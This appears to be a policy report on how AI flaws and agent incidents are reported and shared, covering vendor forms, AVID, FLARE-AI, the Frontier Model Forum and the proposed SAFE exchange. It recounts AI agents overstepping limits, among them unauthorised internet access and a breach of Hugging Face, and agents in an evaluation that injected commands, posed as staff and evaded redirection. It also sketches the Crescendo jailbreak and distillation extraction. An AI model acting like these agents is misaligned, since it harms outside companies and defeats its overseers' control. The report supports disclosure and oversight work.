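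For someone in her position, a ban may be the more realistic threat, and it would also stop her from checking whether the developer had fixed the flaw. She would need the promise from all three companies, because A cannot waive B's right to sue. None of them could waive a patient's rights either, so the safe harbour might not help her much if she copied real conversations into her evidence.

### Three companies and no centre

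Without a centre, the pharmacist has to work out where to send her report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including four forms run by or for three large developers. They checked them between July 2025 and January 2026:

| Form | What it is for | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through the platform HackerOne | Security vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes |
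| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Security vulnerabilities, including some attacks through prompts | 8–9 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through the platform Bugcrowd | Security vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, "Report Content" | Content that breaks policy or does not match expectations | 6–9 | No | No |

Of the four, only OpenAI's content form clearly covers a wrong dose, but it is also the only one with no route to publication and no process for sharing reports with other affected organisations. Google sends complaints about content to separate channels. Anthropic's bounty programme for model safety pays people for flaws they find, but Longpre and colleagues describe it as invite-only. These companies offer better terms to someone reporting an ordinary security hole than to someone reporting a dangerous medical answer.

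The comparison does not include safe harbour, so it can't tell the pharmacist which of these companies would promise not to sue her.

If A, B and C had forms like these, the flaw could easily remain in B's and C's models even after the pharmacist reported it. A accepts her report through its content form and adjusts its model without announcing the change. B's security team replies that the problem is out of scope. She has spent two evenings on forms and never gets round to C. A doesn't tell C, since there is little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors. Nobody tells the pharmacy chain whose chatbot runs on B's model, because the pharmacist doesn't know the chatbot exists.

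Her case is fairly mild because it involves only three developers. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a careful researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more. Many researchers post their findings on social media instead.

### The same report with a centre

If there is a centre, the pharmacist files the report once. Staff check it and send it to developers A, B and C at the same time. They can also ask a fourth developer to put the same question to its own model, which the pharmacist had no reason to do.

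Reaching the pharmacy chain is harder, because nobody has a full list of the products that contain a given model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting organisations subscribe to reports by tag. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to everything tagged as a cybersecurity risk. The pharmacy chain could likewise follow B's model, and a medicines regulator could follow the "health" tag. Reports could then reach the chain even if the centre didn't know about its chatbot, as long as the chain knew it needed to subscribe.

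The centre would also decide when to tell the public. Suppose A corrects its model in 10 days, B needs 40 and C asks for 180. For a security hole, Longpre and Appel's centre would set a delay and consider requests to extend it, because attackers could use the details before C was ready. The wrong dose can do harm without an attacker, because parents are already asking the question and some of them get a dangerous answer each day the centre waits. The argument for secrecy is therefore much weaker here, and the centre should probably warn the public within days, whatever C's timetable.

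The proposal doesn't require C to act, but a centre could tell the public that C had received the report and not fixed the flaw. That would put some pressure on a company with a reputation to protect, and perhaps very little on a small one.

### What people can use in 2026

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), from the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is the closest thing to a public catalogue of model flaws. It accepts security flaws as well as ethics and performance problems, and gives each entry a permanent number. One example from 2025 is a small language model that gave different judgments of the mood of a neutral sentence about where a film was made, depending on the country named. AVID lists this flaw under bias, though it would not qualify for a CVE number.

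AVID is very small, though. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's public site, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports of specific cases, only two of them from 2025. AVID can also be slow to add entries. Someone described the film example on Twitter in March 2022, about three years before it appeared there. Longpre and colleagues found no process at AVID for passing reports to the affected developers, so the pharmacist could record the flaw there but would still have to contact A, B and C herself.

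FLARE-AI is an open-source website for passing on reports of flaws, released on 1 July 2026. Anyone can use it, unlike the confidential exchange among the Frontier Model Forum's members. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site does not accept reports of that material and directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The pharmacist would answer no to all three questions, so the site would treat her case as a hazard. It would then produce a report that both people and software can read, and suggest who should receive it.

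The site is mostly a demonstration so far. Zhu and colleagues say that only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports directly from it. The finder can download the finished report and send it to the others herself without rewriting it. Nobody has yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs.

FLARE-AI also doesn't store reports by default. This avoids building a stockpile of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal, but it means that someone other than FLARE-AI has to settle a publication date and follow up with any developer that doesn't reply.

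CERT/CC does that work for security flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, where CERT/CC and a specialist AI response team review them and arrange disclosure among the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes a US government clearinghouse, launched on 14 July 2026, that uses AI to sort and verify reports of cybersecurity flaws. A law firm's note, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, explains that the clearinghouse helps CISA handle reports in VINCE and does not replace existing disclosure programmes.

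All of this helps a researcher who finds one security hole in three companies' AI products much more than it helps the pharmacist, because CERT/CC's own form is for vulnerabilities and Gold Eagle deals with cybersecurity. The pharmacist's report might reach the developers through FLARE-AI, but no coordinator clearly has the job of making sure they respond.

### Flaws that come and go

Some security specialists doubt that model behaviour belongs in this kind of system. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", while most attacks on AI exploit either the way models normally work or a badly designed application around them. Users would then learn from a model's CVE number only that it has the weaknesses all models have. NVIDIA would reserve the numbers for software and applications where an exploitable weakness can be found. According to the minutes of a CVE Board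 meeting, a working group on AI likewise emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

The lack of a fix is the weaker part of this objection. The CVE Program tells its members to assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, because users may be able to protect themselves in other ways. The pharmacy chain could make its chatbot refuse all questions about doses and refer parents to the packet. NVIDIA's focus on applications is a good reason to send the chain a report, since the chain can't change its chatbot to address a problem it doesn't know about.

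The demand for discrete flaws is harder to meet. The CVE Program separates flaws partly by whether a maker can fix each one independently. If model A also gives a wrong dose for a second medicine, this test may not show whether that is a new flaw, because retraining could change both answers along with thousands of others. The test for products from different makers works no better. A, B and C trained their models separately, so they share no faulty code and the CVE approach would suggest three numbers. But all three may have learned the dose from the same bad web page, in which case the pharmacist has found one problem. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in wording could flood a reporting system.

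These are good reasons to keep most behavioural flaws out of the CVE catalogue, but they don't count against a separate catalogue, such as a larger AVID, that recorded an error rate for each model version instead of labelling it "vulnerable" or "fixed". Suppose parents ask model A the dose question 10,000 times a month. At an error rate of 6%, it gives about 600 dangerous answers. Reducing the rate to 0.5% would not be a patch in the usual sense, but it would prevent about 550 of those answers each month.

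The developer would also need to define when it can close a report. If B's developer changes its model and then sees no wrong answers in 149 attempts, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 attempts without an error. Because a later update could bring the error back, B's engineers should keep the pharmacist's question and ask it again before each release.

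## The Frontier Model Forum's confidential information sharing

The pharmacist had no single place to report a wrong dose to three developers, but developers have a private channel for some of the weaknesses they find. Six of them exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. Outsiders know the agreement's categories and main rules, but very little about what the companies have told one another.

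### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its US tax status is 501(c)(6), the category that includes trade associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it through fees, their representatives make up its operating board, and it does not lobby.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Judging by their titles, at least four worked in policy or public affairs. The founders had planned for some outside influence. *Our purpose*, an early Forum web page, promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds. The 2024 version of *Our mission* still promised one, but the page no longer did by September 2026. The Forum consults outside biosafety experts in a working group, but they advise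 on biology and have no say over the members.

The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members had paid equal shares in 2025, each would have paid $500,000, not much more than the $400,000 of free model use that METR received for its Hugging Face investigation. The Forum manages a separate $12 million research fund, which its founding members and several philanthropists paid for. One grant from the fund supported a test of whether models can help with laboratory work on viruses. The test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

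A company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires at least three years of financial support and sets several safety conditions, including a review process that can delay or suspend a release. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for a year or more. Several companies outside the Forum would probably pass that test, including xAI, which makes the Grok models.

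### What members may share

The agreement came 20 months after the Forum's founding. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to settle the agreement's scope and legal protections. The Forum also tried the easier step of briefing researchers at other members about findings that one member had already published, including OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks from Anthropic.

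A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. In one called Crescendo, which Kumari, in *Explained*, describes, a user asks a series of harmless questions that gradually lead the model to restricted content. Microsoft found that this could work in fewer than ten exchanges. Jailbreaks are the first example in the first of the agreement's three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
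|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, model autonomy |

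One case can fall into all three categories. A jailbreak that makes a model write malware is a vulnerability, the gang using it is a threat, and the model's ability to write malware is a capability of concern.

The Forum limits the exchange to dangers unique to frontier AI, with national security and public safety in mind. The pharmacist's case, in which a model gives the wrong dose of a fever medicine, almost certainly falls outside that limit, even though it looks at first like a weakness in "intended functionality". Developer A would therefore have no reason to tell B about it through the Forum.

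### Nine permitted uses

The Frontier Model Forum also restricts what a member may do with information from a competitor. It allows nine uses, all for safety or security. Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that makes its model write working malware, and shares it. Microsoft could use it in these ways:

| Permitted use | What Microsoft could do with the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Profile the people who use it |
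| Safe development of models | Generate training examples that teach its own model to refuse |
| Incident response | Plan in advance for an attack that relies on it |
| Model evaluations | Add it to automated tests |
| Safeguards | Adjust its filters to block it |
| Safety research | Study why it works |
| Safety guidance development | Revise internal policies on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Raise an alert when an account seems to be trying it |
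| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own systems for the same weakness and repair them |

Microsoft's sales staff could not show the jailbreak to a bank that was choosing between Microsoft's and Anthropic's models. This protection matters a lot to Anthropic because, without it, five competitors could use each report to argue against buying its products.

The rule is easier to apply to information about jailbreaks than to information about capabilities. If Anthropic tells the others that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, their safety teams can prepare. They also learn about a competitor's next product, and a manager who attends both safety and product meetings can't forget it in the product meetings. The Forum's published descriptions of the agreement mention no audit of how members use the information and no penalty for misusing it, though members may have agreed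 to both in private.

### Competition law

Competitors may discuss safety with one another, but they get into legal trouble when an exchange helps them coordinate on matters where they are supposed to compete, such as prices or release dates. A safety warning can easily include such information. For example, a developer might warn that its next model helps novices make a toxin, and mention that the model is due in March at half the price. Those details would help competitors decide when to launch and what to charge.

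The sensible practice is to remove the date and price and send the warning only to people who work on safeguards. The Forum's three narrow categories help because a lawyer can check a message against them much more easily than against a general promise to cooperate on safety. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not published enough detail for an outsider to judge how well they do this.

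The members' lawyers evidently still have doubts. In June 2026, more than a year after the companies signed, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Export controls can matter because companies may need a licence before they show foreign staff technical details that are useful for weapons. Meserole also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that a company had voluntarily given the government.

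Such guidance would make cautious companies more willing to share information. It could also define what they must leave out, which would give outsiders a standard to check them against.

### What the Forum reports, and what it leaves out

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. For example, a defender or an attacker might ask how to exploit a software flaw.

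Three months later, the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not name the improvements or say how many reports members had shared or how many companies had contributed. There also appears to be no independent evaluation of the exchange.

These numbers matter because an exchange can look healthy even when one company supplies most of the information. Suppose members shared 60 jailbreaks in the first year. If each company supplied ten, the exchange would be reciprocal and would probably last. If one company supplied 55, it might soon question whether to keep contributing. The sentence the Forum published in February would be true in either case.

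The Forum could publish a few totals without helping attackers, such as the number of reports in each category, the number of members that contributed at least one, and the median time between finding a weakness and sharing it. Commercial embarrassment is more likely than security concerns to prevent this, since outsiders would want to know which members contributed nothing.

The closest outside evidence comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held in the test, while those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for less than $300.

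Three of the four companies are members, and one of those three did about as badly as the non-member. This suggests that after 16 months the exchange had not brought its members' safeguards to a similar level. But it's weak evidence against the exchange, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was older than the two models that resisted, and a company that knows about a jailbreak doesn't have to spend money on blocking it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also describes a jailbreak that got help with a cyberattack from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two successes were not complete.

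### Agreeing on how bad a jailbreak is

Members also need to agree on which reports deserve attention first. A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen when they don't. Anthropic's Fable model went offline after Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak in it, and the US government became involved. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* could not establish whether the jailbreak was severe, or was a jailbreak at all.

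Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, and a jailbreak is a clear example of what the agreement covers. Amazon may have reported the jailbreak through the Forum, but if so, the two companies did not settle the matter there. The agreement did not require Amazon to go to the Forum first, because sharing is voluntary.

When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it had developed with partners in its cyberdefence programme. The Forum released its own version in November. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* combines scores for four things:

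- how much capability the jailbreak adds
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
- how easily someone can use it
- how easily someone could discover it

A jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chatbot to get working attack code would presumably score high on most of these criteria, while one that takes an expert weeks and yields a single vague hint would score low. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scheme to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities.

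This draft is the closest the Forum has come to a common harm classification that outsiders can use, though it covers only cyber jailbreaks. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December and plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. That test is the right one to start with, because expert reviewers agreed poorly on the severity of AI incidents in MIT's small trial. If the ratings prove reliable, the Forum could publish how many jailbreaks members shared at each level without revealing any of them.

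### The case for keeping the exchange narrow

The Forum limits its subjects for practical reasons. An engineer working on biological safeguards can act on a report of a biology jailbreak, but will soon stop reading if the channel also carries complaints about biased hiring tools. A narrow scope also lets the Forum connect the people who build defences. Meserole likewise advised Congress to prioritise the usefulness of reports over their number.

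It also doesn't want sharing with competitors to trigger a duty to notify a regulator, which could discourage sharing. In the earlier calculation, which assumed confidentiality, a report cost its author 4 units and brought each other member 4, so three contributing firms were enough for a reciprocal exchange. If one report in five also led to an official notice that cost 30 units in legal work and bad publicity, the expected cost of sharing would rise from 4 to 10, and the exchange would need four firms. If the notice cost 100, the expected cost would be 24. Each company would receive only 20 even if all six took part, so none would gain by sharing.

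The argument works against a reporting duty triggered by sharing information, but it is much weaker against one triggered by an incident. If the law requires a notice whenever an agent breaks into an outsider's system, the developer owes that notice whether or not it also tells its competitors, so sharing adds little to its burden. Sharing does create a dated record that the company knew about the problem. Lawmakers could limit how authorities may use records from the exchange, and the exchange would then no longer be a reason to keep reporting laws narrow.

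Meserole went further and argued that building on trusted channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He is probably right about speed, since the Forum itself took 20 months to agree on three categories. But he was recommending his own organisation's approach, and no published figures supported his claim that it would be more effective. Three of the Forum's members have since planned a new standards body of their own.

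### Copying a model through its outputs

The best-documented use of the Forum in 2026 concerned adversarial distillation, which costs its members money. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies do this legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes outsiders covertly distilling a developer's model, usually in breach of the developer's terms.

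The copier first collects many answers from the teacher. The most valuable ones include the steps the teacher took to reach its result, which developers usually hide from users. A copier can try to get around this by asking the teacher to explain its reasoning, to correct someone else's, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. The copier then trains the student on these answers.

Pooling information makes such a campaign easier to spot. Suppose a copier opens 1,000 accounts at each of three developers and sends each developer 300,000 questions. Each account sends only 300, as a busy customer might. But if the three developers compare their records and find the same question templates or payment details, the 3,000 accounts start to look like one customer.

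Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, described the effort as a plan to work together against industrial espionage and the theft of proprietary information.

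The Forum presents copying as a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases it openly, anyone can use those abilities without restriction. Meserole told Congress that any effort to secure America's critical infrastructure would be ineffective without action on distillation. The concern is reasonable, but the claim is overstated, since a water company that replaces its outdated software is safer from every attacker, including one with a copied model.

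How much the information sharing serves safety depends on which capabilities are copied. Stopping someone from copying a model's hacking skills protects both the public and the developer's sales. But the Forum's list of likely targets also includes general reasoning and reading diagrams, and a competitor that copied those would mostly threaten revenue. The permitted uses don't separate the two motives, because a company that blocks a copier "for security" also protects its sales. Bloomberg described competitors seeking an edge in a global race, which suggests that commerce was at least a large part of the motive. Commercial interest may also explain why three rivals cooperated so openly on this subject.

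Joint action against copiers raises its own competition problem. If three leading suppliers exchange lists of suspects and all cut off the same company, they have jointly shut out a competitor, whatever their reasons. In a footnote to his testimony, Meserole asked for legal guidance on distillation in particular.

Sharing could also harm innocent customers. The Forum acknowledges that every method it describes has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. An automated detector could flag the pharmacist as a copier because of her 600 near-identical questions, and if the companies shared that suspicion, she might lose all three accounts at once. Customers named as suspects in such an exchange need a way to appeal, and the Forum has not described one.

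### The Hugging Face breach

None of the three categories was designed for a developer's own agents harming an outsider. "Threats" covers attacks on frontier models, but in July the models were the attackers. "Vulnerabilities" covers weaknesses in models, but the agents exploited a flaw in JFrog's software. "Capabilities of concern" fits best, since the agents showed both hacking skill and autonomy, but it covers only what a model can do, not the victim or the damage. OpenAI could have filed a report under that heading from late May, when one of its teams noticed agents with unauthorised internet access. The published rules set no deadline, and the report would have gone to five other developers but not to Hugging Face, the company that most needed it.

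The Forum appears to have made no public statement about the July breach, in which agents broke into Hugging Face. As of 10 September, its *Publications* list included a 31 July brief on AI agents and biological tools but nothing about the breach. The November announcement of the jailbreak ratings doesn't mention it either. Members may well have discussed the breach privately, but they have not confirmed this.

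On 4 June, the Forum's Meserole told Congress that developers could contain agents by firmly limiting the environment they run in and the tools they can use. By then, agents at OpenAI, which helps to fund the Forum, had already been on the internet without permission for more than a week. Meserole probably didn't know, since the responsible leaders at OpenAI had not understood this themselves. A member can have access to good shared guidance and still not follow it in its own test systems.

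The breach also gave critics of confidential sharing their best example. The Record reported that when OpenAI first admitted responsibility, it did not disclose what data the agents had reached or how long their access had lasted. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were publicly demanding details. OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone", but gave no date. The head of Hugging Face called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). If OpenAI had briefed the Forum during those weeks, five of its competitors would have understood the attack before the public did, and perhaps before the victim.

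Secrecy is easier to justify for a jailbreak that still works, as with any unfixed security flaw. Once AI agents have broken into a company, that company has a strong claim to know how, and delay mainly protects the developer. In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, for the public, for trusted experts, and for the developer alone. A similar scheme for incidents could give the harmed party the full account immediately and the public a shorter one.

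That would require the Forum to share with outsiders, which it has promised to do, but there is no public sign that it has. In February 2026 it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this, and in June Meserole described an agreement among the same six companies. The November announcement quotes people from all of them except Meta and names no new participant.

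Admitting xAI or another developer would cover more models, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and would probably fail the Forum's first condition for membership. On 16 July, Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but did not know whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI took four more days to recognise them. Through a shared channel open to victims, Hugging Face could have sent technical traces from that log to all six developers on the first day, and one of them might have recognised its own servers.

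## The Linux Foundation's proposed incident exchange and open-weight models

In August 2026, Hugging Face helped draft a proposal for the kind of reporting channel it had lacked in July. Companies would use the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI agents. SAFE would identify recurring problems and publish advice. Its sponsors, the members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, also promote open-weight models, which are the hardest models for any reporting scheme to cover. Once people download such a model, its developer can't take back the copies or see how people use them.

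### Who wrote the draft and who has joined

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft on 4 August as a request for comments. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the first version to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other Alliance members. Nvidia had launched the Alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. About three dozen organisations joined at the start, and eight days later there were more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Such quick growth suggests that joining commits a company to little. Members do not yet have a duty to report, because SAFE is still a draft.

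Several Alliance members develop large models, including Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). SpaceXAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum, so the Alliance includes at least one frontier developer that the Forum does not. But Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still absent in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Unless they join, SAFE's rules won't bind OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents caused the break-ins that led to the proposal.

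Asked why OpenAI was not a member, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, told Tech.eu that the Linux Foundation was still vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of companies. This backlog could explain OpenAI's absence if it had applied, but Weatherford did not say that it had.

Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reported that Nvidia handed the Alliance over to the Linux Foundation about a month after the launch. In early September, Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) listed SAFE among the Alliance's active projects. The Alliance does not appear to have published a revised draft since. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback". He was speaking for a sponsor as the comment period opened,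 so his remark is weak evidence of what other companies thought after reading the draft.

### What members would report

Axios lists three kinds of event that members would have to report. An AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

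Members would also report certain near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports. A breach usually makes the news, but nobody publishes anything when an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, even though other companies with similar agents would want to know what it tried.

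*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an example from October, when the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They tried to inject commands into its database and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. The OECD would probably call this a hazard because nobody was harmed. Under SAFE it looks like the third kind of reportable event, since the agents carried on after Trajectory had tried to stop them.

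SAFE covers much less than the public incident databases. It excludes a wrong dose from a pharmacy chatbot, and probably also the false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model used a public form. Neither is clearly a security incident.

The rule on intent is the most useful part of the draft for classifying these events. Under it, intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable," and a belief that the environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report". The two coders in the MIT example could disagree about whether the July breach was intentional and still agree that SAFE required a report.

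Developers may well need that rule. Anthropic re-created one of its own incidents as a simulation and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions much less often than the model in the original incident, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. This was true, so the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network. But if an agent wrongly assumed that a real company's servers were simulated, its developer would be tempted to call the incident a testing error and do nothing further.

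The third kind of event depends on what the operator suspects, so a company that never looks at its agents' logs never triggers the rule. The first two kinds don't have this problem, although someone still has to notice them.

Members would also preserve evidence. TinyFish's newsletter article *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) counts nine categories in the draft, including prompts, tool calls, the agent's permissions and any human approvals. This would help investigators a lot, but only if the evidence still exists when someone discovers the event.

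### Who would control the findings

The Linux Foundation wants no single company or part of the industry to control SAFE's findings. SAFE's governing body would represent the different groups involved, and the same process would apply to open and closed models. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", so they could not order an investigation or block a finding.

How the Alliance allocates seats will strongly affect how much influence model developers have. The many security and business software companies will outvote the few that train large models if each member has one vote, but a handful of model developers will have as much say as dozens of security firms if each sector has one vote. Either arrangement would keep any single vendor from controlling the findings.

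The rules for observer status also have to specify what observers can read. If a regulator's staff can read confidential reports, a company that files one has in effect told its regulator, but staff who can read only what SAFE publishes learn no more than the public does. The Alliance could let observers see patterns and recommendations but not individual reports, which would give governments useful information without discouraging companies much from reporting.

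### The breach on SAFE's timetable

Under the draft, members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would also have 72 hours to warn customers about a credible exposure of their data. A public report of the preliminary facts would follow within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and an update on repairs within 90 days.

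If OpenAI had been a member in July, the breach would have counted as unauthorised access to a third party's system. The dates below run from 20 July, when OpenAI recognised its own agents:

| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | At once | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Warn exposed customers | 23 July | Hugging Face had already advised its users on 16 July |
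| Send SAFE a confidential report | 24 July | SAFE did not exist |
| Publish preliminary facts | 19 August | OpenAI made announcements on 21 and 28 July and published its technical report on 26 August |
| Report on repairs | 18 October | In August, OpenAI was still reviewing why it had missed the warnings |

OpenAI's actual disclosures would have met most of these deadlines. The full technical report came a week after the 30-day limit, but the July announcements probably contained enough to count as preliminary facts. The only substantial addition would have been the confidential report, which would have given SAFE's analysts details by 24 July that were not made public for another month.

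SAFE could have made a much bigger difference in May. The agents' two uses of exposed Hugging Face credentials, on 13 and 26 May, both look like unauthorised access. Four business days from 26 May is 1 June, almost six weeks before the breach, and Hugging Face would have heard even sooner. But the OpenAI staff who noticed some of the agents' activity in May would have had to recognise it as reportable.

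SAFE would also have given Hugging Face, as the victim, somewhere to send its attack log on 16 July, whether or not OpenAI was a member.

The deadlines would have had more effect in a later case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal in June. OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Even if OpenAI found the breach on the last day of August, its report to SAFE would have been due on 4 September, and its notice to Australia would have been due before that.

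OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, admitted in October that the company should have been much faster. He promised immediate notice once OpenAI is confident that an incident has occurred, but did not commit to a deadline. He said some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know immediately. SAFE's staged deadlines would suit both, since the victim gets a warning at once and the analysis can follow.

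The 30-day limit is also strict by current standards. IT Brew reported that the median delay in Manifold Security's ledger of agent incidents was 70 days. However, Manifold counts from the agent's first action, while SAFE's limit would presumably run from discovery.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The Alliance modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for civil aviation. Pilots can report incidents to ASRS even when they may have broken a rule, for example by straying from an assigned altitude. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* says that ASRS has received more than a million reports and that NASA has never revealed a reporter's identity.

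The system gives the pilot several reasons to trust it. The report goes to NASA, which can't punish pilots, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the report. It sends the strip with the pilot's name back to the pilot as proof of filing and doesn't keep a copy. The FAA waives the fine for an inadvertent violation reported within ten days, unless the case involves a crime, an accident or a repeat offender.

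Because reporting is voluntary, even a million reports can't show how often something goes wrong. The waiver also affects which events people report, since a pilot who fears a fine has a stronger reason to file than a mechanic who noticed a confusing sign. If people report 60 of every 100 altitude errors but only 5 of every 100 confusing signs, altitude errors will look 12 times as common even if both happen equally often. The reports are still useful because an engineer can fix a confusing sign after reading about it once. SAFE would have the same bias, so its totals would be unsuitable for ranking developers.

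SAFE's sponsors have taken the comparison with aviation too far. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the software around an agent, which records everything it does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. In American aviation, flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, while NASA's system relies on pilots and others to volunteer their own accounts of mistakes. A complete agent log is much closer to crash evidence than to a voluntary report, but SAFE would ask companies to share such logs on the understanding that usually applies to voluntary reports.

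NASA's reporters are also individuals, while SAFE's duties would fall on organisations. A company's lawyers would probably read each report before the company submitted it. An engineer at OpenAI who was worried about the agents' notes in May could have reported them through an individual channel without first convincing a manager. The Alliance could add such a channel fairly cheaply, though people who used it would need protection from their employers as well as from regulators.

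### The protections that SAFE lacks

| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | An agency that neither regulates airlines nor sells to them | The exchange itself, under the Alliance |
| Names | NASA removes them and returns the identity strip | Removing names is a principle, with no working system yet |
| Protection from punishment | The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported in time | None |
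| Published lessons | Reports without names | Tests, detection rules, recommended settings and guidance |

SAFE compares well on published lessons, because a test that another developer can run immediately is more useful than a written warning. Its move to the Linux Foundation also gives it a host that doesn't sell AI models, although the Foundation has taken a side in the debate over open models.

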